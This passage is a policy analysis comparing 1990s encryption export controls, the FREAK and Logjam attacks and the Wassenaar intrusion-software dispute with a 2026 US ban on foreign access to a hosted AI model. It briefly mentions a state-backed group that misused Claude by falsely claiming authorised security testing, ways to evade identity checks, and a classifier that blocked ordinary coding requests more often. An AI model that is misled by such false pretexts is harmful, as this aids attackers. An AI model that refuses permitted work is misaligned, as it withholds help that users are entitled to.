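In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that companies could then export software with 56-bit keys if they submitted plans for products with "recovery features", which would let someone other than the user unlock the data. The administration also sought limits abroad, and in 1998 it got them through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among several dozen states on which arms and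 dual-use goods to control. Its members added intrusion software to their list in 2013.

On January 14, 2000, the Commerce Department published much looser rules for encryption exports, according to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) of the Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS. Companies had to submit products for review before selling them and report exports afterwards, and officials could still examine sales to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. According to Ruohonen and Kimppa's *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), the European Union ended its controls on encryption trade between members, also in 2000, and the United States then relaxed its controls on exports to those countries. The remaining American controls depended more on the buyer than on the strength of the encryption.

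### What the 40-bit limit meant

An encryption key of n bits, each 0 or 1, has 2^n possible values. An attacker with no better method tries them one by one and finds the right one, on average, about halfway through, so each extra bit doubles the work.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA decrypted an order form sent to Netscape, maker of the leading web browser, in the browser's "secure" mode. It took him eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found a 40-bit key in eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer. The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all.

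At the student's speed, trying every 56-bit key would take 2^16, or 65,536, times as long as trying every 40-bit key, or about 2,700 years. Trying every 128-bit key would take 2^88, or roughly 3 × 10^26, times as long as the 40-bit search, or about 10^25 years.

Faster computers reduce these times, but not by enough to threaten the longest keys. The National Research Council committee assumed that computing speed doubles every 18 months, so each extra bit adds 18 months of protection. At that rate, a 56-bit key would take 24 years to become as easy to break as a 40-bit key was in 1996, and a 128-bit key would take 132 years. An attacker with money can break a 56-bit key sooner. The committee expected 56 bits to be enough for most businesses for about a decade, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

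The committee looked for a technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit, found none, and concluded that the figure was most likely a political compromise. Many people outside government assumed that the NSA could easily break any encryption it allowed to be exported.

### How strong encryption got out

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that encrypted email. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, where people abroad could download it. US authorities investigated Zimmermann for possible export violations but closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then PGP was one of the most widely used programs for secure email.

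People could also get around the controls by printing source code, which could leave the country legally even when the same code on a disk couldn't. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

Philip Karn, an American engineer, had tested this distinction with *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that came with a floppy disk containing the source code printed in the book. When Karn asked for a ruling, the State Department let him export the book but not the disk. One cryptographer objected that terrorists could type in the code from the book.

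The government had some reason to restrict the disk. Typing in pages of code takes time and introduces mistakes, and the National Research Council committee pointed out that controls of this kind work by putting up several imperfect barriers. Officials also worried that releasing the disk would make it hard to refuse a licence for similar software. However, once one person has typed the code in correctly, everyone else can copy the file, so the barrier delays hardly anyone after the first foreign user.

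Companies also had legal ways around the rules. An American firm could sell the source code of a program without encryption to a foreign firm, which could add its own encryption and sell the result. In early 1996 RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software.

### Counting foreign products

By the end of the 1990s, foreign companies had built a large encryption industry. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. Of the 805, 139 came from Britain and 104 from Germany. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard. The paper also identified 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption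 products.

The survey received funding from Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that lobbied against the controls, and two of its five authors worked for a company that sold security software. The survey listed the products it counted, so critics could check them, but the list doesn't show how many people used the products or how well they worked.

Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. The 1996 committee had found serious faults in several foreign products just by reading their brochures and manuals. One British program accepted keys of up to 78 characters and recommended at least six, using letters and digits without distinguishing capitals. Six such characters allow 36^6 combinations, or about 2.2 billion, roughly as many as a 31-bit key. A customer who chose a six-character key would have had weaker protection than the American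 export version offered. The committee's examples show that a foreign product could advertise a strong cipher and still be a poor substitute, though the committee didn't think American products were necessarily better.

The German company Brokat is better evidence of substitution than the overall count. According to a government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote, Brokat won business by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within four years it had half the European internet banking market and enough American customers to open a US branch. Encryption brought in at most 10% of its revenue, so American companies were losing sales of banking software as well as encryption.

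Foreign companies could also add stronger encryption to American products. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that passed traffic from a 40-bit export browser through its own 128-bit encryption, so customers could get stronger protection without changing browsers.

George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* page states that the 1999 survey "arguably" led to changes in the controls. The survey team presented its findings to Congress on June 10, and the administration announced the relaxation on September 16. The timing is consistent with that claim, but other pressures could also explain the change. Congress was considering its own encryption bills that year, though none went beyond committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The government was also losing a court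 case.

### What the Bernstein case decided

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm that he wanted to publish and discuss at open meetings. The export rules might have required him to get a licence first. In February 1995 he sued, arguing that the rules made people get the government's permission before speaking. US courts rarely allow such a requirement, which is known as a prior restraint.

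In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss the case and held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. She later ruled the licensing scheme unconstitutional, and did so again after the Commerce Department took over the controls. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed with her, two to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and little judicial review.

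The appeals court then agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any rehearing. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 after officials indicated that they wouldn't enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

The case therefore left no binding appeals court ruling against the controls. In April 2000, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, a law professor's case, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't decide whether the controls were lawful. A judge in Washington had dismissed Karn's suit over the *Applied Cryptography* disk in March 1996, weeks before Patel's first ruling.

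Bernstein's victory was mostly practical. His case gave the government a reason to rewrite the rules before a higher court could strike them down. The panel's objections are no longer law, but they describe the kind of licensing that judges are likely to distrust. Lutnick's open-ended letter of June 2026 has some features of that kind of licensing.

### What the intelligence agencies gained

Intelligence officials told the National Research Council committee that their ability to read foreign communications would inevitably decline, and that the controls were meant to delay this. The controls also gave them information, because a company that wanted an export licence had to show the government how its product worked. This helped officials influence what companies sold abroad.

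Supporters of the controls pointed out that few foreign businesses used encryption and that much of the traffic intercepted around the world was still readable. The committee accepted that the controls had a "nontrivial impact". American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software such as word processors. A government study published in January 1996 found no such foreign products.

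Built-in encryption mattered because few people will install a separate program to protect their messages. PGP was free, but a company's computing department would usually want a product maintained by a known supplier. By limiting what American companies put into ordinary software, the government could keep most foreign users on weak encryption or none, even though anyone who cared enough could get something better.

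This also explains how the controls could be useful even though they leaked. An agency that intercepts messages can still read those that people don't bother to encrypt. The committee observed that two copies of a good encryption program abroad would pose no plausible threat to national security, but that 20 million might. Far fewer leaks would be enough to defeat a control on hacking tools, because one capable group with the right tool can attack thousands of victims.

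The controls don't explain all the readable traffic. Few Americans used encryption even though they could legally use any kind they liked, so lack of interest must explain some of the low use abroad. The committee thought lack of interest and the controls were probably both responsible, but it couldn't say how much each contributed. The controls also had the least effect on the most important targets, since major powers designed their own encryption and some targets already used systems that were unbreakable for all practical purposes.

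The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. It wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit encryption easily if they gave the government full technical details in confidence. It also wanted the limit to rise as computers improved. Keeping some controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt.

The committee's main argument was that strict controls could backfire, because if American products stayed too weak, foreign customers would eventually buy stronger ones from companies that Washington couldn't influence or inspect. The committee thought American intelligence would be better off if those customers bought American software with 56-bit keys. Brokat's rise over the next few years suggests that it was right about the danger, at least in banking.

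### Weaker products at home

American law did not limit the encryption that companies could sell to Americans. But US technology companies made about half of their sales abroad, and marketing and supporting two versions of a product was expensive. Many therefore sold the export version to everyone.

Netscape offered two versions of its browser. The boxed version sold in American shops had up to 128-bit encryption, while the version anyone could download had 40-bit encryption. Downloading was much more convenient, so more Americans used the weak version. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace with a stronger one if they knew and cared enough to.

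The FBI told the National Research Council committee that the controls had quite possibly held back sales of encryption products within the United States. Police who wanted to read suspects' messages presumably welcomed this, but it hurt companies trying to protect their trade secrets.

The export controls could also leave American companies exposed abroad. The committee heard about a multinational company whose customer support offices in China were broken into, apparently by Chinese nationals who copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it difficult to install encryption there because a Chinese company owned the site.

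The lost sales are very hard to estimate. The committee estimated that the affected market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year, but couldn't determine its size to within a factor of 100.

### FREAK and Logjam

The harm continued after the controls ended because engineers had built the weak encryption into the web. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one. In the 1990s the designers of this system included weak "export-grade" methods so that American servers could communicate with foreign browsers. After 2000 almost nobody needed these methods, but many servers still accepted them.

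Matthew Green, a cryptographer who helped coordinate the disclosure of the first attack, explained in *Attack of the week* (2015) why this had seemed harmless. Modern browsers and servers were supposed to choose strong encryption whenever both supported it. Experts believed hardly any servers still offered the export methods. An attacker would also have to break a 512-bit RSA key, which seemed like too much work to repeat for every connection.

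RSA keys are longer than the keys discussed above because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number, which is much faster than trying every value. Exported products could use RSA numbers of up to 512 bits to exchange their secret keys. By 2015, factoring a 512-bit number cost about $100, according to Threatpost.

All three assumptions turned out to be wrong. In March 2015 Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues disclosed an attack called FREAK, which they described in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015). An attacker between a browser and a server changed the browser's request to ask for export-grade RSA. The server replied with a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they hadn't asked for it. The attacker could then factor the key and read or alter the traffic. Servers often reused the same key until they restarted, so a few hours of factoring could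 compromise many connections.

Many web servers also accepted the export methods. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export-grade RSA when the attack became public. Among secure servers at the million most popular web addresses, the share was 9.6%. Administrators soon reduced the first figure to 6.5%, but the second only to 8.5%. Slides published by OSSIR (2015), a French computer security association, list the NSA's website, nsa.gov, as vulnerable.

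Logjam followed two months later. It was a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a secret key. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that it needed no browser bug, because the server signed its half of the exchange without stating whether it was using the normal or the export version. An attacker could therefore ask the server for the export version and pass the weak reply to the browser as a normal one.

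The Logjam attack took little computation to repeat because so many servers used the same primes. Each Diffie-Hellman exchange uses a large prime number, and most of the computation needed to break the exchange depends only on that prime. After a week of preparation for one 512-bit prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute. They found that 8.4% of secure sites among the top million addresses accepted the export version, and that 92% of those sites used one of two primes.

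The export rules are only partly to blame. The more common of the two primes entered Apache, a widely used web server program, in 2005, five years after the government relaxed the controls. Engineers kept supporting the weak methods long after they could have removed them, and browser makers wrote the bug behind FREAK. But companies created those weak methods because of the rules. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, argued that the regulations weakened protocol design enough to harm people using modern encryption.

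These scans counted servers that an attacker could have exploited, not attacks that took place. The controls harmed security, but the harm may have been small compared with the value of the messages that intelligence agencies read in the 1990s, and that value is also unknown.

### When such a control buys time

The history supports a fairly modest case for export controls. A country that restricts exports of something others can make may gain some delay, but it may also leave its own people with weaker products for longer than it intended. Both effects depended on conditions that may not hold elsewhere.

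The delay depended on American companies' dominance of ordinary software. Strong ciphers were public, but few foreign companies could match Microsoft or Netscape, and customers chose software mainly for features other than encryption. Other countries' controls were generally looser, and the committee warned that a single country without strict controls would be enough to produce a competitor. Once foreign companies sold good products with strong encryption built in, the American limits mostly reduced American companies' sales.

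The weakness lasted because companies sold the same weakened products at home and abroad, and those products had to work with millions of other computers whose owners were slow to update them. A hosted model is less likely to leave a lasting weakness, because the provider can replace it on its own servers. But Anthropic's customers at home were also worse off, first when the company switched Fable 5 off for everyone and then when its new classifier blocked ordinary coding requests more often.

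American AI companies had a weaker hold on their market in June 2026 than American software companies had in 1996. Anyone could download a Chinese model that found simple flaws about as well as Fable 5, so export controls could do little to delay access to that ability. The Mythos line still led in complete attacks on defended networks, and that lead was closer to the position that made the encryption controls useful for a few years.

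## What did the Wassenaar dispute over intrusion software show?

The dispute showed how hard it is to define hacking tools by what they do without also covering the tools and knowledge that defenders need. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for breaking into computers, mainly to keep spyware from repressive governments. Security researchers objected that the wording covered much of their own work, and waited four years for exemptions. The controls changed how some spyware companies behaved, but there is little evidence that the controls kept spyware from governments that wanted it.

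### How the Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, a Cold War body through which 17 states restricted sales to the Soviet bloc and China. Its *About Us* page lists 42 members, including the United States, Japan, India, Russia and almost every EU country. China and Israel are not members.

The members keep one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods, and usually meet each December to change them. Every member has to agree to a change, and they negotiate in private. The Arrangement isn't a treaty, so a change has no legal force until a country puts it into its own law. Each government decides whether to allow a particular sale. Ruohonen and Kimppa point out that, unlike CoCom's members, Wassenaar's members have no formal way to review or veto one another's exports beforehand.

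Countries can therefore agree on a text but apply it very differently. The EU copies changes to the control lists into a law that binds all its members, though each national government issues its own licences. US agencies usually rewrite the text before adopting it. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that South Africa's law referred to the 2010 lists, so later additions had no effect there until the country updated its law. Israel isn't a member, but its law refers to the latest version of the lists.

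### Why France and Britain wanted new controls

After the Arab Spring of 2011, it emerged that North American and European companies had sold surveillance technology to security agencies in countries such as Libya and Bahrain. According to Maurer and Diamond's *Data, Interrupted* (2015), critics blamed France and Britain in particular for allowing these exports, and each government eventually proposed an addition to the dual-use list. Security was a motive as well as human rights. IFEX, citing the Financial Times, reported that Western intelligence agencies worried about other states using some of this technology for espionage.

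The French proposal covered systems for monitoring internet traffic on a national scale. It applied only to products that met all of several conditions, such as extracting and indexing message content and mapping a person's contacts. The British proposal covered "offensive cyber tools", such as the programs that Hacking Team in Italy and the British-German company Gamma sold to governments for secretly taking over a suspect's phone or computer.

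The members adopted both controls in December 2013. Within about a week, Privacy International cautiously welcomed them in *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*. It warned that the French control might be too narrow to catch some of the most worrying systems, and that the British one was broad enough to cover products nobody had meant to include. Nearly all the later dispute was about the British control.

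### What the definition covered

Under the members' definition, intrusion software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's "standard execution path" so that the program carries out instructions from outside. An image file that gets past a computer's protections and makes the photo viewer start another program would qualify.

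The members controlled the equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They didn't control intrusion software itself, because researchers have to exchange samples to study how it works. Briefing slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement listed a commercial malware toolkit for police as a controlled item. They also listed penetration-testing software, which companies use to attack their own systems and find weak points. Malware samples, open-source testing tools and reports that researchers submit for a reward were exempt.

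This two-step design didn't protect researchers as well as its drafters had hoped. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued that defenders also need to generate intrusion software and communicate with it. For example, antivirus companies run captured malware in a sandbox, which is software that communicates with the malware in an isolated environment so they can watch what it does. Researchers were also building programs that generate attacks automatically, so that software makers could see which flaws were dangerous enough to fix first.

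Some of their examples are less convincing. They thought the definition covered Detours, a Microsoft library for monitoring and patching running programs, because Detours alters execution paths. But the definition also requires software to evade monitoring or defeat a protection, and Detours doesn't obviously do either.

Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling software that sends data out of a device without informed permission from its user or administrator. This definition is closer to what is wrong with spyware, since an antivirus program may use the same techniques but has the owner's consent. But it would not cover a tool that only sabotages computers, which matters if the controls are meant to protect national security as well as human rights.

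### Reporting a flaw to a foreign company

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a program made by a company in Berlin. She writes a short piece of code that uses the flaw to open the Windows calculator, a common and harmless way to prove that an attack would work. She also writes notes on how the attack gets past Windows's protections and how to make it work reliably. The company wants the notes as well as the code, because the notes help it judge how serious the flaw is and fix the underlying cause.

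In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a US version of the controls. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, quoted BIS's explanations in his public comment, Bratus (2015). Under BIS's reading, the researcher could have sent the attack code to Berlin without a licence, because the proposal did not control intrusion software itself. She could also have described the flaw and its causes. But her notes, which would have helped the company stop the attack, might have counted as technology for developing intrusion software, and she would have needed a licence to send that to any country except Canada.

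She could have avoided the problem by publishing the notes, or by sending them to the company on the understanding that they would become public, because the regulations don't cover published information. But software makers often want such details kept secret, especially when the software runs industrial equipment that is hard to update. The proposal was therefore more lenient toward a researcher who published a way to attack a program than toward one who privately warned its maker.

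BIS distinguished explaining a flaw from explaining how to exploit it. Bratus replied that a detailed account of a new flaw's causes is what someone needs to exploit it, so a researcher couldn't easily tell when she had gone beyond explaining the flaw. He also warned that a company without the full explanation might block only the demonstrated attack and remain vulnerable to similar ones. Under the deemed-export rule, the researcher might have needed a licence to discuss confidential notes with a foreign student in her own laboratory.

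### From the 2015 proposal to the 2022 rule

US agencies usually adopt Wassenaar changes in about six months, but they took 17 months just to publish a proposal for the 2013 controls on intrusion software. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), was stricter than the text the members had agreed. The bureau wrote that the controls on technology included "proprietary research" on flaws and how to exploit them. It also planned to refuse most licences for products that supported zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker.

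BIS offered no exception for transfers within a company. Iván Arce, a security expert whom Bratus consulted, described a US company whose foreign subsidiary wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. The head office already owns the testing tool but would need a licence to send it, and attackers could exploit the flaw while the company waited.

BIS received almost 300 comments, and companies such as Google, Cisco and Symantec opposed the proposal. *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019) recounts that BIS published answers to 32 questions, but these brought more objections. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry groups that the United States wouldn't adopt the intrusion software controls and would ask the other members to delete them.

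The other members didn't agree to delete them. A first attempt at renegotiation failed in December 2016, and a year later the members settled on three changes. They replaced the wording about "operating" and "communicating with" intrusion software with the narrower "command and control". They exempted basic software updates authorised by the system's owner. They also excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them) or "cyber incident response" (doing the same for an attack).

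The researcher's notes to Berlin clearly fall under the disclosure exemption. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report on Fable 5 for Anthropic in 2026, had worked to make the Arrangement fit security research better. Grooten (2017) welcomed her account of the changes in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*. He noted that many who report flaws are individuals or small companies, for whom export paperwork would be an obstacle.

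The United States took nearly four more years to adopt the revised controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) set out an interim rule, which took effect in March 2022. The rule includes an exception that lets companies send intrusion tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception doesn't cover heavily restricted countries such as Iran, or government customers in a longer list of countries that includes China. It also excludes many private customers in China and some other countries, though banks, insurers and hospitals there can still receive the tools. Exporters can't use the exception if they know that someone will use a tool on a computer system without the owner's permission.

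| What someone sends from the United States | 2015 proposal | Rule since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack code proving a flaw, to the software's foreign maker | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished notes on how the attack works, to the same maker so it can fix the flaw | Licence probably needed, except for Canada | No licence |
| A penetration-testing product, to a private company in Germany | Licence needed | Usually no licence |
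| The same product, to a government agency in China | Licence needed | Licence needed |

BIS estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year under the new intrusion entries could use the exception and only about 50 would need a licence application. These figures are rough because nobody had kept export records for the new categories. BIS also put the yearly cost of the rule's paperwork at $2,520, but that covers only the time companies spend filling in applications, not working out whether they need one. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2022), one commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, but none offered an alternative.

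### Did the controls hinder spyware companies?

Hacking Team said in February 2015 that it was complying with the new controls and would ask the Italian government for permission to export. In July, hackers published about 400 gigabytes of its files, which showed that it had dealt with security agencies in more than 20 countries, including Sudan and Uzbekistan. The leak is weak evidence that licensing had failed, because the EU had applied the controls only since January and many of the sales were probably older. In 2016 Italy revoked the company's general export licence, so it had to seek approval for individual sales outside the EU. The licence requirement gave officials some power over the company, but they used it only after the leak.

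Maurer and Diamond describe other companies that changed course. VUPEN, a French company that sold zero-day exploits, told customers that it would supply only approved agencies in approved countries, even though the controls didn't strictly cover the exploits themselves. It was also rumoured to be considering leaving the EU. Netragard, an American firm, stopped buying zero-day exploits, but mainly because a sale it had made to Hacking Team had become public.

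Gamma opened an office in Switzerland in 2013 and applied for export licences there, then reportedly withdrew the applications. Maurer and Diamond take this as a sign that regulation might push companies outside the Arrangement's member states. But Switzerland is a member, so Gamma may instead have been looking for a more lenient government within the group. The timing also weakens their interpretation, since the members adopted the controls only in December 2013.

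A licence requirement lets a government stop a sale, but it also achieves little if the government wants the sale to go ahead. Israel's NSO Group later became the best-known seller of spyware, and it exported its Pegasus program under licences from the Israeli defence ministry. Governments used Pegasus against journalists and activists.

The overall effect on sales is hard to measure. Maurer and Diamond observed in 2015 that governments knew little about which companies were exporting what to whom. Counting refused licences would leave out sales that companies gave up without applying for a licence and sales they moved elsewhere.

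The controls had an early effect on defenders. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew as sponsor of Pwn2Own Mobile, a hacking contest in Japan, citing difficulty getting export licences in time. Hewlett-Packard had been buying the details of new flaws that contestants demonstrated and passing them to the software makers to fix. Zerodium, a company that supplied flaws to private clients including governments, offered to buy the contestants' work instead. Maurer and Diamond acknowledge that Hewlett-Packard may have withdrawn partly to lobby for looser rules, but the incident shows how a control on attack tools could send flaws to people who won't fix them.

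### Was it only bad drafting?

Supporters of such controls can reply that the problem was the wording of the 2013 text, which the members later fixed. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they had meant to control systems for spreading and running intrusion software, not the exploits that researchers use. The 2017 changes brought the text closer to that aim. BIS received only 12 comments on its 2021 rule, compared with almost 300 in 2015. The EU had also applied the original wording with much less criticism, which suggests that the American proposal caused some of the trouble by being stricter.

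This reply is largely right about disclosure, but the members kept the definition of intrusion software and added exemptions that depend on why people are sharing information. They didn't find a better technical description of an attack tool. The US rule also depends heavily on who receives the information. Defenders still use the same techniques as attackers, so each legitimate purpose needs an exemption, and drafters can miss some. Commenters on the 2021 rule pointed out that researchers also share attack techniques when they have no particular flaw to fix. Another commenter complained that companies would have to check whether a foreign researcher worked for a government before discussing a flaw. BIS replied that the rule didn't cover many of the activities researchers were worried about, but kept the check on government ties.

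A control on what AI models can do would have the same problem. A rule covering any model that can find serious flaws would also cover the models that defenders use to find and patch those flaws. The current Wassenaar wording probably doesn't cover a general-purpose model like Fable 5, because nobody specially designed it to generate intrusion software. Removing the "specially designed" condition would cover Fable 5, but it could also cover ordinary programming assistants.

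Exemptions based on purpose are also harder to apply to a hosted model. The researcher in Boston knows she is writing to the company that makes the software, whereas a model usually receives only the user's own account of what the answer is for. The Chinese state-backed group that misused Claude in 2025 claimed to be running authorised security tests. To apply such an exemption, a provider would need to check its users' identities and purposes, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.

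### Could a shared list work for AI models?

A controlled product is harder to replace with a foreign one when many countries apply the same control list. If Germany had applied the American limits on encryption in the 1990s, Brokat would have had less to offer its banking customers. If France and Japan controlled AI models in the same way as the United States, a customer refused by an American company couldn't simply turn to a French or Japanese one.

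The Wassenaar Arrangement would help much less with the substitutes that mattered most in June 2026, because the best free alternatives to Fable 5 were Chinese and China isn't a member. Russia is a member, so it could block any proposal to add AI models to the control list. Even if all 42 members agreed, each would still decide for itself which sales to approve.

The process is also slow. The EU applied the intrusion controls about 13 months after the members agreed on them, and the United States took more than eight years. Anthropic's researchers expected other models to match Mythos Preview within a year. If the members had started negotiating when it appeared, other developers would probably have caught up before even the EU could apply a control.

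Some of that time was useful, because BIS asked for comments before its 2015 proposal took effect and researchers explained what was wrong with it. Lutnick's letter took effect the day he sent it, and Anthropic's customers found out what it covered by losing access. Wassenaar members could save time by agreeing on a category of models before the next dangerous one appears. But they would have to define the category by what the models can do, without yet knowing which defenders would depend on them.

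## Can a ban on foreign nationals be enforced on a hosted model?

A provider can switch off a hosted model for everyone within hours, but it can't reliably shut out foreigners while letting Americans in. On June 12, Anthropic didn't know which of its users were foreign persons, because it had never needed to ask. A ban based on where a customer's company has its headquarters is easier to enforce, but it works better against AI labs than against spies.

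### Why hosting helps

After volunteers in Europe scanned PGP's printed source code in 1997, the US government could not recall the program. Anyone with a copy could run it and pass it on without leaving a record. Fable 5's users never had a copy of the model, so Anthropic could cut them all off the evening Lutnick's letter arrived.

Hosting also gives the provider evidence of how its model is used. A provider that keeps its customers' prompts for 30 days, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, can notice that hundreds of accounts are sending similar requests and close them all. It can also cut off someone it let in by mistake, whereas it can't take back code that has been published.

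### What Anthropic knew about its users

People who signed up for Claude gave a name, an email address and a phone number, according to Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*. Anthropic could also estimate a user's location from their internet address and see the billing country of anyone who paid. Neither location nor billing country establishes nationality. A German engineer who lives in Seattle and pays with an American card looks American, but she is a foreign person unless she has permanent residence. An American student in Paris with a French bank card looks foreign, although Lutnick's letter also covered exports to any destination and so may have barred him anyway.

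Checking passports wouldn't have been enough either. The law allowed permanent residents and some refugees to use the model, but a passport check would have excluded them unless the provider also examined their immigration papers.

Anthropic could probably have enforced part of the ban that evening by blocking every foreign internet address. Some users abroad would have evaded this with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes traffic appear to come from another country, but most would have lost access. Foreigners inside the United States, whom the letter covered through the deemed-export rule, were harder to exclude. If Lutnick had left them out of the letter, Americans at home might have kept access to the model.

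### A check that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 60 million held by foreign nationals and 40 million by US citizens, and its identity check misclassifies 1% of each group. The check would admit 600,000 foreign nationals and block 400,000 citizens. If all those citizens appeal and each appeal takes a reviewer ten minutes, the appeals would take about 67,000 hours, or one 40-hour week for nearly 1,700 reviewers.

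These errors are a bigger problem for Lutnick's stated aim of keeping out foreign military intelligence than for reducing foreign use in general, where keeping out 99% of foreigners might be enough. A spy who fails the check can open another account. If each account has an independent 1% chance of passing, someone who opens 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100). The chance is lower if the provider notices the repeated attempts. A spy can also use an American's real identity, which would pass far more than 1% of the time.

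Licensing individual users wouldn't have solved the problem either. If one in 1,000 of the 60 million foreigners had applied, BIS would have had to review 60,000 applications.

### Consumer accounts

Anthropic was already preparing identity checks for some consumer accounts when the letter arrived. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, a user submits a passport, driver's licence or other government ID along with a selfie. Persona, an outside company, makes a template of the face in the selfie and compares it with the document.

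An ID check can confirm who someone is without establishing their citizenship. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that most states' driver's licences don't show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them. A US passport would prove citizenship, but many Americans don't have one.

Anthropic's new privacy policy mentions citizenship and nationality data, so the law firm HSF Kramer presumed that Anthropic had changed it to comply with the ban. This is doubtful, because Gizmodo reports that Anthropic updated the policy on June 8, four days before the letter, and had announced its work with Persona in April. An Anthropic engineer said the checks were unrelated to Fable 5 and applied to a small subset of users.

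Checking everyone would be a much bigger undertaking. Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting face data without proper consent. A provider that did this once to each of 100,000 Illinois users could owe $100 million to $500 million. The checks also create a store of sensitive documents that someone could steal. The Next Web reports that a security incident had already exposed about 2,500 Persona files, though it is unclear how sensitive they were.

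### Business customers

Anthropic's new identity checks didn't apply to business subscriptions, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. Employers are better placed to check their staff, because American employers must already confirm that each person they hire may work in the country. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also leaves business customers in charge of the personal data that they and their users enter.

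After the June letter, the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that businesses map which users, departments and countries had access to the two models, and find out whether foreign employees, contractors or affiliates could reach them indirectly. Customers would do most of this checking, and Anthropic would have to trust their answers. Contractors are harder to check than employees, because a business may know little about the people another firm sends.

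Even a correct list of foreign staff wouldn't stop Fable's answers from reaching foreign nationals. An engineer in Chicago can paste an answer into a chat with a Canadian colleague in Toronto, and Anthropic would see only the engineer's request.

### Cloud resellers and products built on the model

Businesses could also use Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, where Anthropic had to restore access separately after the controls ended. The cloud company has the contract with these customers, so it would have to do much of the checking. It had little reason to build a nationality check, since BIS told cloud companies in 2009 that they didn't have to ask about it. If some companies checked less carefully than others, a barred customer could go to the least careful one.

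Products built on a model put another company between the provider and the user. If a shop's website uses Fable 5 to answer customers' questions, Anthropic sees only the shop's account, and visitors are anonymous even to the shop. To enforce the ban, the shop would have to ask visitors for proof of citizenship before answering their questions, and it would almost certainly switch to another model instead.

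Greenberg Traurig warns that the same problem affects internal tools and AI agents that send requests to a model automatically. An agent might work overnight for a team with members from five countries, making it unclear whose nationality matters. Some systems also adopt a provider's newest model by default, so a business could be using a controlled model without choosing it.

### Anthropic's own employees

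Employees are the easiest group to check. Anthropic collects nationality, citizenship and right-to-work information from job applicants, and it can restrict access through its internal permissions. Checking employees would take little effort, but losing foreign researchers could badly hurt the company, especially if it needs them to repair a model's safeguards.

### How much access leaks

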